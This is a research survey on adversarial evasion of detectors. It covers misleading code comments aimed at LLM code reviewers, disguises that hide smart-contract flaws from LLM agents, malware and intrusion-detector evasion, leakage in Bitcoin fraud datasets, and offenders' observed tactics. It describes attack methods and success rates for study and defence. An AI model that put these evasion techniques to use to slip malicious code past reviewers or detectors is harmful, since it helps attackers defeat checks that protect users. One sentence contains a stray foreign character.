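Comments explain code to human readers and don't change how it runs. A malicious programmer can write comments claiming that a flaw is safe. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that such comments had little effect on LLM reviewers. The study tested eight LLMs on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, using several styles of comment over 9,366 trials.

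Adding comments designed to hide the flaw changed the miss rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, depending on the LLM. Thornton's summary describes these as changes in the detection rate, which would have the opposite signs. The range comes from 773 matched pairs of trials, with and without the misleading comments, and no LLM's change was statistically significant. The weakest LLM found 58% of the flaws with the misleading comments and 53% without them.

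Schefold attributes the difference to what the LLM can check. With source code, it can compare a comment's claim with the code beside it. In bytecode, a false statement may be one of the few readable things. The jump from 42% to 98% with source code supports this explanation, but the two studies also tested different kinds of code. Thornton's programs contain ordinary flaws with misleading comments added, whereas Schefold's contracts hide a deliberate theft in the program itself.

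Thornton and Schefold also scored answers differently. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. An answer that repeated a comment's assurance that there was no SQL injection, a common database flaw, could therefore count as a detection. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case. Schefold rejected keyword scoring because a rationalization uses the same words as a correct warning. Thornton could therefore have counted some rationalizations, the failure Schefold found most troubling, as detections.

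Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports that comments refined against the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time on four source-code detectors built on older LLMs. Access to the source therefore does not by itself protect every detector from an attacker who adapts. In tests by the internet security company Cloudflare (2026), misleading comments could reduce detection of malicious code to 53%, but very large files reduced it to between 12% and 18%. Large size is less useful to a contract's author because Ethereum limits the size of each contract. Among Schefold's nine deceptive contracts, size had almost no relation to detection.

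The best defence in Thornton's tests was to give the LLM the findings of a conventional code scanner, which raised detection to 97%. Thornton had selected only flaws that such scanners can find, so the findings often pointed to the flaw. This defence would not have worked on Schefold's contracts, where Slither and Mythril found none of the drains. These scanners search for known flaws, and each step of the theft looks ordinary by itself.

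### Owners who hide flaws from attackers

Concealment can also protect an honest owner. Attackers can use LLM agents, which run tools and take many steps on their own, to search published contracts for flaws that the owner cannot repair after deployment. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose DeLLMGuard, a disguise that hinders such searches while keeping the source code public.

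The disguise separates the address that users call from the address where the source code appears. An agent that starts from the first address has to work out how the contracts are connected before it can study the right code. The original program still runs unchanged, and a separate step confirms this by comparing its bytecode before and after the disguise. This is a stricter test of validity than Tran and Vo's, which checks that the altered code compiles.

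Huang and colleagues tested three agents on 387 contracts with known flaws, most of them from real attacks. The agents correctly explained the flaw in 23.5% of runs on the original contracts and 6.6% of runs on the disguised ones. The table covers the 341 contracts that were not already split between addresses.

| Version of the contract | GLM 5.2 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 28% | 14% |
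| Comments added | 29% | 25% | 18% |
| Source code withheld | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| Full disguise, source code public | 13% | 4% | 3% |

As in Thornton's experiment, comments alone had little effect. Withholding the source had a large effect, even though these agents, unlike Schefold's LLMs, could use decompilers and other tools. The full disguise worked at least as well as withholding the source, because publishing the source doesn't help an agent that never finds it.

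The disguised contracts still contain flaws, however, and an attacker needs to find only one that is profitable to exploit. The GLM agent correctly explained the flaws in 50 of the 387 disguised contracts. Huang and colleagues report that the disguise remains effective when the agent knows how the disguise works, but an attacker could build a dedicated tool to trace the connections and give the agent the right source code.

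The disguise also hinders independent researchers who look for flaws. Auditors hired by the owner receive a map of the connections, but Huang and colleagues accept that outsiders may have to do more work. A scammer could use the same separation to hide a deceptive contract's code from automated checks. FinDet already has trouble with exploiter contracts that keep their malicious code at another address.

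## Experiments on malware and network intrusion detectors

Malware writers, like smart contract developers, control every instruction in a program and can test it privately before releasing it. Researchers were attacking malware and network intrusion detectors long before anyone attacked a blockchain detector. They have since run altered programs to check whether the programs still work, tested commercial products, and retrained detectors to resist their attacks. Researchers have done little of this so far in experiments on Ethereum accounts.

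### Android malware in 2020

Pierazzi, Cortellazzi and colleagues tested the problem-space theory on Android apps when they first published it in 2020. They collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, using labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners. Their first target, DREBIN, lists the permissions, web addresses and other components in an app, gives each a weight and adds up the weights. Their second target, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weight more evenly across components, so an attacker has to change more of them.

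The attack copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The copied code never ran, so it should not have affected what the malware did. But both detectors inspect an app without running it, so they counted the new components. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

| | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Detected before the attack | 5,330 (90%) | 4,108 (69%) |
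| Altered apps built without a software error | 85% to 90% | 73% to 80% |
| Share of those apps that evaded detection | 100% | 100% |

The lower figure in each range is for a more cautious attacker, who kept adding code until the app scored as harmless by a comfortable margin. The 100% success rate leaves out apps that the code-editing tool failed to build. If those apps count as failures, the attack succeeded against Sec-SVM 73% to 80% of the time. A better tool would presumably raise that figure, since bugs caused those failures, not the detector.

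Hardening did more harm than good in this experiment. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, missed 31% of the malware before any attack, compared with 10% for DREBIN, and detected none of the altered apps that the tool could build. Attackers had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but one piece of copied code adds many features at once, so the apps that evaded it had much the same overall statistics as those that evaded DREBIN. The number of changed features therefore overstated how hard Sec-SVM was to evade.

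The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. This test would show whether an app crashed on opening, but not whether its malicious function still worked.

### Android attackers who know less

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, attacked seven Android detectors by adding the same kind of harmless code, but without privileged knowledge. Their attacker could submit each app up to twenty times and learned only whether the detector classified it as malicious. They trained the attacker on a substitute detector using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The trained attacker then chose what to add to each app and when to resubmit it.

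On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection within twenty submissions. The rate was 96.6% when the substitute had the same design as the target. An attacker who added code at random and kept resubmitting succeeded 59.4% of the time. Much of the danger therefore comes from being able to add code and resubmit. Apps prepared in advance to fool the substitute evaded the target only 43.3% of the time.

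McFadden and colleagues calculated the detector's response from the known effect of each piece of code on the features, without building the altered apps. This shortcut is reasonable because the pieces come from earlier work on real apps, but the build failures in the 2020 experiment suggest that a real attacker would do somewhat worse.

The tests also included only the minority of malware that all the detectors had caught beforehand. Even without a deliberate attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 36% of other malware from that year. As malware changed over time, they missed 64% of malware from 2022 and 95% from 2024.

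### Malware that behaves differently each time

A detector that watches a program's behaviour runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and records its API calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Code that never runs does not change this record, so it cannot fool the detector. An attacker has to add calls that the program makes when it runs.

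*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) added such calls to Windows malware and kept the original ones. The main difficulty was that the same program can make different calls each time it runs, depending on timing and the state of the computer, so a change designed around a recording of one run may have no effect on the next.

The researchers first edited only the recordings. Adding at most 20% more calls let about 97% of the malicious recordings evade a detector that the attacker fully knew. The researchers then built the altered programs and ran each one five more times. The table shows how many of these new runs evaded the same detector for two versions of the attack, one that used only the longest of five earlier recordings and one that used all five.

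| Limit on added calls | Types of call available | Designed on the longest recording | Designed on all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 6 to 9 | 72 of 73 runs (99%) | 80 of 90 runs (89%) |
| 5% | Any number | 249 of 416 (60%) | 629 of 723 (87%) |
| 20% | Any number | 455 of 800 (57%) | 837 of 1,120 (75%) |
| 120% | Any number | 806 of 1,414 (57%) | 1,018 of 1,571 (65%) |

The published figure of "up to 99%" is therefore based on 73 runs, or about 15 programs at five runs each. The totals also grow as the limits loosen, which suggests that the researchers counted a program only if their search had found an attack within the limit. If so, the share of all malware that could evade the detector is lower than the percentages in the table.

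Against a second detector that the attacker had not seen, 47% to 63% of runs succeeded. But that detector was not fit for use. At the strict setting its designers recommended, it missed the original malware, so Digregorio and colleagues relaxed the setting until it wrongly flagged 10% to 33% of harmless programs.

The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues listed the calls that a program made in every run before the attack, then checked that each one appeared in at least one run afterwards. This is a better test than checking whether an app starts, although a program could pass it and still fail to do its damage on some runs. They consider 89% a lower bound because normal variation between runs can be mistaken for lost functionality. They report evasion and preserved behaviour separately, so the share of programs that both evaded detection and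 kept their behaviour may be lower than either figure.

### Attacks on products in use

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attachment, so that a PDF, for example, goes to a malware scanner for PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika instead of the scanners. Google had published the model, so the researchers had full knowledge of it. They made it misidentify 90% of files across seven common types by changing 13 bytes in each file, while keeping the file in a valid format.

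The 90% success rate was against Magika, not Gmail. The researchers used one malicious PDF to show that malware could get through the whole Gmail system. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they had to remove its file extension, which may prevent a victim's computer from opening it. They confirmed that the malicious function still worked in the files used for this demonstration, but not in the other files.

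The researchers then worked with Google's engineers to find a defence. Keeping a separately trained copy of the model private reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of that success by training many substitute models. Adversarial training stopped helping once the attacker changed more bytes than had been changed in the training examples. Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model. Even a well-resourced attacker then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This protects against attacks designed on the public model, but not against someone who obtains the private model and its key.

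Commercial antivirus scanners have been harder to evade than research models. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes an attack that adds entries to the list of system functions a Windows program imports. Twenty additions lowered one research detector's recall from 87.5% to 30%. When the researchers submitted altered files to VirusTotal, the number of scanners that flagged them fell by 54.5% on average, so a file that 40 scanners had flagged would still be flagged by about 18. The paper bases its claim that the malware still works on the fact that the attack never removes imports.

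*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier results, which follow the same pattern. One attack evaded the research model MalConv 99% of the time. Another evaded commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time, and a third evaded only 12 of the 70 detectors on VirusTotal. Commercial products probably do better because they combine machine learning with other checks, such as searching for the exact code of known malware.

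### Hardening a detector with realistic changes

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, trained a component of a well-known commercial antivirus product against attacks that use only changes malware can make. The component reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning added or replaced items in these reports, such as file names and commands. Over 15 rounds, the researchers added its successful attacks to the training data and retrained the component.

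The table shows the attack success rate against the version that separates malware from harmless programs.

| Training | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 80% |
| Adversarial, with gradient-based examples | 72% | 72% |
| Adversarial, with realistic changes | 0% | 1.6% |

An average report has about 1,000 items, so these limits let the attacker alter nearly everything that could be changed. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at 99%. The gradient-based examples gave almost no protection, much as Dyrmishi and colleagues found when they trained a malware detector on unrealistic examples.

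Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee. If the best possible attacker limited to a given list of changes succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, the detector is robust to that list with probability *p*. This is close to a definition, and the best attacker is hard to find. They trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector, which is a demanding test, but a stronger attacker may exist.

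The researchers changed the reports rather than the programs themselves, because building and running every version would have taken about seven years on their equipment instead of 45 hours. They confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes can be made without breaking the malware. All 17,600 malicious programs came from three families, chosen because they run without an internet connection, so the detector may be less robust to other kinds of malware.

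The guarantee also covers only the changes on the list. McFadden and colleagues hardened Android detectors using half of the available pieces of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. A company could therefore measure high robustness in its own tests and still be vulnerable to attackers who use harmless code that those tests left out.

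When the training covered every piece, it reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 9.9%. It also worked fairly well against the greedy attack from the 2020 experiment, which succeeded 16.3% of the time although the training had not used it. Training on the greedy attack worked less well. Afterward, that same attack succeeded 35.6% of the time and the learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time, probably because a greedy search keeps choosing the same few changes and produces less varied examples.

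Hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score in their first month from 80 to 75, a smaller loss than Sec-SVM's. Monthly retraining on new apps weakened the protection, raising the success rate of an attacker trained on the original, unhardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered versions of the new malware in each update kept the rate at 0.6%. This attacker did not adapt to the hardened detectors, so these rates are more optimistic than the 9.9% for an attacker trained against them.

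### Flow statistics and real packets

Many network intrusion detectors use flow statistics, which summarise a connection by the number of packets, their sizes and the time between them. The defender's software computes these statistics from the packets an attacker sends. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes attacks that edit the statistics directly from those that produce traffic somebody could replay on a network.

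Suppose an attacker sends five packets separated by gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 5 seconds, and the detector treats the long gap as suspicious. The attacker can split it into two 2.5-second gaps by sending another packet halfway through.

| | Packets | Duration | Mean gap | Longest gap | Standard deviation of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 8 s | 2.0 s | 5.0 s | 1.7 s |
| One packet added | 6 | 8 s | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | 0.7 s |

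One packet changes four of the five statistics, so an attack that edited only the longest gap between packets would produce statistics that don't match any real connection. *NetDiffuser* (2026) therefore treats the mean, spread and maximum of the gaps as a linked group.

Researchers who edit flow statistics use different methods to keep the features consistent with one another. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction, then recalculates the features that depend on them. However, an attacker can influence the victim's replies but can't directly set how many packets and bytes they contain.

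*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) leaves out features that describe only the replies and allows changes to 42 others. After each change, it rounds the counts and puts every minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. These repairs can still let impossible records through. For example, the toy connection could keep its five packets and its mean gap of 2 seconds while its duration rose to 20 seconds, although its four gaps would add up to only 8. The limits on the size of a change are also looser than they look. The smallest limit, 0.05 on the study's standardised scale, lets a typical feature grow by about 18%, and the largest, 0.5, lets it grow about fivefold.

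An attacker who alters packets avoids creating records that real traffic could not generate. As *PLAA* (2026) points out, the altered traffic has to obey the network's protocol rules but does not have to resemble the original. However, the attacker can change only outgoing packets and has to send each one before knowing how the connection will end. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that predicts the statistics of the unfinished connection and uses them to choose the next change. The attack evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

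Sheatsley and colleagues' edits to flow statistics succeeded more than 95% of the time. The two rates come from different data and detectors, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder it is to work with packets, though it is consistent with real traffic being harder to control than a table. *Tarallo* gives a fairer comparison because it用 the same detector throughout. With up to 20% more calls, success fell from about 97% on edited recordings to between 57% and 75% when the altered programs ran. Some of that drop may have occurred because the real programs had fewer types of call to choose from.

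### Where the blockchain results agree and differ

Attackers can evade both malware and blockchain detectors even when they can only add code or transactions. The Android attacks added harmless code without deleting any of the malware, and Frankart and colleagues' attacker evaded the weakest Ethereum detector by adding two or three transactions. Permanent records therefore give little protection to any detector that lets harmless-looking activity offset suspicious activity.

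Detectors in both fields also become outdated quickly. The random forest that Agarwal and colleagues trained on malicious Ethereum accounts detected none from a later period. The Android detectors stayed effective for longer but still missed most malware from the following year. An evasion test on old data can therefore miss this decline in detection, which can be a larger problem than evasion.

The malware results are another reason to doubt the phishing detectors that Alghuried and colleagues retrained and tested on the same kinds of change. The Android detectors did almost as well when tested that way, but failed nine times in ten when the attacker could make new changes.

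Repeated attempts to evade a detector are riskier with blockchain payments than with malware, because a failed payment stays on the ledger and may draw attention to the account. A malware author can discard a version that fails and submit another, which is how random additions succeeded 59.4% of the time. Smart contracts are closer to malware in this respect.

The effect of a change is easier to predict on a ledger than in malware, which can behave differently from run to run. But each change on a ledger requires a transaction fee, so it costs more than adding a system call to malware, which is almost free.

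Gmail's defence worked by hiding how the model reads a file. The operator of a blockchain detector could similarly keep its choice of features secret. How well this would work is unknown, because the attacks on Ethereum account and transaction detectors all targeted models in research settings. In a deployed system, other checks might stop an account that the model misses, as they seem to do in commercial antivirus products. But an attacker might find an easier target elsewhere in the system, as Nasr and colleagues did in Gmail.

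## Audits of the datasets on which blockchain detectors are tested

An evasion experiment measures how much worse a detector performs when offenders change their behaviour. That drop is informative only if the detector had learned to recognise fraud. If it had instead learned a spurious pattern in the dataset, such as which addresses appear in the training set, an attack might disrupt that pattern and lower the detector's performance without hiding any fraud. A weak detector might also look robust because the attack left the pattern intact. In 2026, several teams checked the most widely used Bitcoin datasets for such patterns and found serious cases.

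### The Elliptic datasets

A Bitcoin transaction sends coins from one or more input addresses to one or more output addresses. In 2019, Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, released a dataset of 203,769 transactions and 234,355 links that show where one transaction spent coins from another. According to *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019), Elliptic labelled a transaction illicit if the owner of its input addresses was, for example, a scam or a ransomware group, and licit if the owner was, for example, an exchange. The label therefore depends on who sent the money, not on how it moved. More than three quarters of the transactions have no label.

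The transactions form 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Each time step covers less than three hours, and no links connect transactions in different time steps. Every transaction has 166 features, whose meanings Elliptic kept secret. According to the paper's abstract, some features are based on non-public data, but according to its main text, all use only public information. Later work recovered 151 of the 166 from the public ledger, so the private information is probably mostly in the labels.

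Elmougy and Liu (2023), in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*, extended the Elliptic dataset into Elliptic++, adding 17 features per transaction and data on 822,942 addresses. An address is labeled illicit if it took part in at least one illicit transaction, even as the recipient, so a shopkeeper paid once by a scammer gets the same label as the scammer.

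*The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Elliptic2, a dataset of clusters, which are groups of addresses that seem to have one owner. Its labels apply to subgraphs, small sets of clusters through which money passed between two known parties. A subgraph is labelled suspicious if the money went from an illicit cluster to a licit one, and licit if both ends were licit.

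| | Elliptic | Elliptic++ addresses | Elliptic2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | 46,564 transactions | 265,354 addresses | 121,810 subgraphs |
| Illicit or suspicious | 9.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Label depends on | Owner of the input addresses | Any part in an illicit transaction | Owners at the two ends of the path |

### Features computed after the fact

Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out what most of the original features mean by matching them to the public ledger. Elliptic calls 94 of the features "local", but only 21 of those describe the transaction itself. The rest summarise data about the addresses involved, such as the total each has received. Elliptic computed these totals once, about 87,000 blocks (some 20 months) after the last transaction in the dataset. A model classifying a payment from 2016 can therefore use information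 about what the sender did in 2018, which a detector running at the time of the payment would not have.

The totals can also identify an address, because they are the same in all its transactions. A model trained on an illicit address's transactions can recognise that address in the test data and classify its transactions correctly, because the label also depends on the sender. Šafář and colleagues argue that this inflates published scores, but they do not measure by how much.

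It also makes the dataset awkward for evasion tests. If an offender had made one more payment before Elliptic computed the totals, the features of all the address's earlier transactions would have changed too, so an experiment that edited only one row would produce records that no ledger could generate.

### Graph neural networks without the test period

Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 time steps and tested them on the last 15. A random forest reached an F1 score of 0.788, and the best GNN reached 0.720. Later papers reported GNN scores of up to 0.77, but Maganti found that these models had processed the test-period graph during training. He therefore retrained several models on a graph containing only the first 34 steps, with ten runs of each.

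| Model | Uses the links between transactions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 0.821 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.775 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.689 |
| Attention network | Yes | 0.610 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.549 |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 0.503 |

Maganti presents this as overturning a consensus, but the random forest was already ahead in 2019. He quotes its score that year as 0.64 instead of 0.788.

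The protocol still let in some future information. The features include the totals from after the test period, which may have favoured the forest, since trees are good at memorising exact values. He also stopped training each neural network when its test score ceased to improve. This favoured the GNNs, though they still scored lower than the forest. The 0.821 is therefore not a reliable estimate of performance on new transactions.

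Maganti's most surprising result is that random links worked better than real ones. GraphSAGE scored 0.290 with the real links, 0.380 with the same number of links placed at random, and 0.316 with no links. Maganti suggests that many of a criminal's trading partners are legitimate, so averaging over them makes the criminal look legitimate too. The three-hour snapshots may also contribute, because they leave out many of the transactions that supplied the coins.

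But GraphSAGE scored 0.689 with real links in the main test. The 0.290 from the link experiment is much closer to the 0.294 it scored when trained on the whole graph, so that experiment probably used the weaker training method. Under the stricter method, real links helped slightly. A random forest given only GraphSAGE's internal representations scored 0.684 when the network had used links and 0.649 when it had not.

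The reason for the gap between 0.294 and 0.689 is also unclear. Maganti attributes it to links between the training and test periods, but the dataset contains no such links. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over all the transactions the network processes.

### Rebuilding the Elliptic++ address features

The address data in Elliptic++ came with descriptions of its features but no formulas. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, reconstructed all 55 features from the public ledger and matched the released values for at least 99.9% of labelled addresses. This let them recompute the features without using later transactions.

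Liang and colleagues also split the data by when each address first appeared, training on addresses from steps 1 to 34 and testing on later ones. The original test set was the last 30% of the file, which is not in date order.

| Test | Random forest, F1 | Logistic regression, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, released features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Split by date, released features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
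| Split by date, features without later data | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The forest's entire drop in performance came from splitting the data by date. Removing later data changed the features of only 1.45% of training addresses, and the rise from 0.257 to 0.291 is no larger than the typical variation between runs. The share of illicit addresses was about 5% in both periods, so a change in that share does not explain the drop.

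Liang and colleagues attribute most of the original score to leakage, the model's access to information it would not have in use. However, a split by date also tests the model on a later period, when the crimes may have changed. Another possible explanation is that the forest learned when crime was common, which would help little on later dates. It may have learned this from four features that are block numbers, such as the block in which an address first appeared, much as the Ethereum phishing models apparently did from timestamps. Retraining without those four features would show how much they matter.

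### Recognising the sender

In *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, Uddin (2026) tested whether models recognise laundering or only known launderers. For Elliptic2, he built a lookup without machine learning. For each cluster that sent money into a subgraph, it calculates the share of that cluster's training subgraphs that were suspicious, then uses the highest share as the subgraph's score. For Elliptic++ transactions, he gave a gradient-boosting model similar records of each input address.

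He then repeated the tests with senders held out of training. On Elliptic2, some very busy senders had to stay in both the training and test sets because they connect almost all the subgraphs. The table gives PR-AUC.

| Information used | Elliptic2, random split | Elliptic2, senders held out | Elliptic++, random split | Elliptic++, senders held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
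| Sender's record only | 0.954 | 0.413 | 0.340 | 0.107 |
| All features | 0.975 | 0.746 | 0.986 | 0.892 |
| Features described as sender-free | 0.619 | 0.186 | 0.980 | 0.883 |

On Elliptic2's usual random split, the lookup did almost as well as a model with 456 features. In that split, 91% of suspicious test subgraphs had a sender that also sent money into a suspicious training subgraph. The movement of money carried some information, since 0.186 is about six times better than guessing, but most of the performance came from the sender.

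A model that relies on senders can still be useful. Bellei and colleagues asked an exchange to check 52 accounts that had received money from subgraphs their model flagged. The exchange linked eight to money laundering or fraud and had suspicions about six more, whereas fewer than 0.1% of all its customers had a known link to either crime. The score of 0.746 with senders held out also suggests that models can recognise types of criminal sender absent from their training data. That score is an average over splits whose results varied widely, depending on which large criminal sources were in the test set.

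Uddin calls the shortcut negligible on Elliptic++, where a sender is a single address. People often use a Bitcoin address only a few times, and only 47% of test transactions in the random split had an input address that also sent money in the training data. The low score for sender records supports Uddin's conclusion about memorised addresses.

The last row is weaker evidence. The supposedly sender-free features for Elliptic++ are the "local" ones. Šafář and colleagues identified most of these as address totals, including totals for the sender, so the 0.883 result does not show that a model can recognise an illicit transaction from its own content. Uddin also did not group addresses by owner, so one criminal's addresses could be in both the training and test data.

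### What a shortcut means for an evasion test

None of these audits ran an evasion attack. They measured performance on unaltered records, and the consequences for attackers are inferences from those measurements.

An offender can try to evade a detector that relies on identity by adopting a new identity. A new address is enough against a detector that looks up single addresses, but the senders in Elliptic2 are clusters of addresses. Analysts often build clusters by assuming that all the input addresses of a transaction have the same owner. Müller and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, report that this method fails almost completely for some services. An offender who never combines coins from old and new addresses in one transaction would prevent this method from linking them directly.

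However, a new identity can itself look suspicious. When senders were held out, Uddin scored subgraphs only by the share of their senders absent from the training data, and reached a PR-AUC of 0.462. This worked because legitimate money mostly came from large services that were also in the training data. A launderer might therefore look less suspicious by first passing the money through one of those services. Elliptic2 could not record that evasion, because the new path would start at a licit cluster and so be labeled licit.

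A shortcut can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector recognises a criminal's address by the exact total it has received, 8.3 bitcoin. If the address receives another 0.1 bitcoin, the detector no longer recognises it, and the researcher records a successful evasion. A detector that had learned patterns typical of laundering might not have been affected.

Researchers could also make the opposite error and overestimate a detector's robustness. If they rerouted money inside Elliptic2's subgraphs but left the senders unchanged, the detector's output might barely change because it relied on sender features, which alone gave a PR-AUC of 0.969 on the random split. Testing on senders absent from training would reduce both errors. None of these audits covered Ethereum data, so they don't establish whether the GNN that missed 78.4% of disguised offenders had learned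 a shortcut.

### When ordinary change looks like an attack

The next table shows how one of Maganti's GraphSAGE models performed at different times. Nobody altered any of the transactions.

| Time step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 58% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.012 |
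| 49 | 11.8% | 4% | 0.027 |

Between steps 42 and 43, recall lost 84% of its value in about two weeks. Weber and colleagues attribute the fall to the sudden closure of a dark market at step 43. An analyst who saw only the recall figures might instead conclude that offenders had found a way to evade the model. The figures seem to come from the weaker training method, but every model that Maganti tested, including the random forest, collapsed at the same point.

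Maganti argues that the models failed because illicit transactions became rare. Rarity would lower precision, but it does not explain why a model with a fixed threshold would miss a larger share of the remaining illicit transactions. It also does not explain step 49, where illicit transactions were as common as in training and the model still missed 96% of them. A change in the type of crime fits these results better. Maganti also links the decline to events in early 2019, more than a year after the data ends.

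He recommends retraining on recent labels. But Weber and colleagues had already retrained a random forest on the correct labels after every step, and it still could not reliably detect new illicit transactions after the closure.

Experiments that alter a record and score it again avoid this problem because the date and type of crime stay the same. The problem does affect comparisons between different periods, such as the one in which Agarwal and colleagues' random forest caught none of the later Ethereum accounts. An operator whose detector starts to miss more crime has the same problem, and would need other evidence of evasion, such as accounts that change their behaviour soon after the detector flags them.

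## What offenders have been observed to do

Researchers played the offender in the experiments described so far. Real offenders also evade detectors, but the known cases mostly involve simpler methods, and some apparent evasion has other causes. Someone who hides harmless text in a phishing email is trying to fool a classifier. A thief who sends a transaction by a route that no monitor watches avoids the classifier altogether, so retraining the model does not help. Scammers may also switch to a new trick because it earns more, whether or not a detector had caught the old one. All three behaviours reduce the number of offences a detector catches.

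### Hidden text and altered logos

The clearest cases of offenders fooling classifiers come from email. Traditional spam filters score a message by the proportion of suspicious words in it. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), by the security company Barracuda, describes phishing emails that dilute those words with harmless text that the filter reads but the recipient cannot see. Barracuda detected more than a million of these emails between April and July 2026. The figure includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so it measures attempts rather than successes. Adding small transfers to a blockchain account to lower its average transfer size works the same way as adding harmless text to an email.

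Evasion is an old tactic, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of spammers who misspelled the words that filters looked for. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on more than a year of observations, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and malicious emails than in legitimate ones, so hiding content can backfire by giving filters another clue.

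Microsoft (2026) found a similar campaign by accident. Its researchers had written a rule to detect invisible characters in emails, expecting to catch hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. Instead, they found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters. Daily matches jumped from a few thousand to about a hundred times that on 9 February 2026, and peaked at over 2.3 million two days later. Such a sudden rise suggests a few coordinated campaigns rather than many scammers discovering the trick independently.

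The evidence from phishing websites is harder to interpret. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied a commercial detector that checks whether a page imitates a well-known brand. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers also published 100 evasive pages. According to PromptRiskDB, an online database of attacks on AI systems, 25 of these changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. The part of the system that compares images missed the pages, but other parts identified them.

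A blurred logo may be a deliberate disguise or a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, so not all of these pages are evidence of evasion.

### Transactions that monitors never see

An Ethereum transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a validator adds it to a block. Some security systems watch this queue for attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi), the lending and exchange services that run as smart contracts. When a system detects an attack, it can offer a higher fee to get a protective transaction processed first. An attacker can prevent this by sending the attack transaction privately to the block's producer.

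Ren, He and colleagues (2025) found in *LookAhead* that 80 of 142 DeFi attacks on Ethereum used private submission. The share rose from 44.4% in the first half of 2022 to 77.8% in the second half of 2023. Avoiding detection may not be the only reason. Private services became popular because bots watch the mempool for profitable transactions and get their own processed first. A bot could take an attacker's profit this way, so attackers would have reason to hide even without any security system. Interpreting the rise also requires figures for honest traders, who may have moved to private services over the same period.

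Attackers who submit a theft privately can still reveal their target when they deploy the contract that carries it out. In July 2023, an attacker used a private transaction to take more than $3 million from the DeFi service Conic Finance. The attacker had deployed the contract for the theft 36 seconds earlier, and the target's address was readable in its code. Conic had an emergency stop that its operators could have used. Ren and colleagues therefore built Lookahead, one of the detectors later compared with FinDet, to examine new contracts instead of pending transactions. In over 60% of the attacks they collected, at least 100 seconds passed between deployment and theft.

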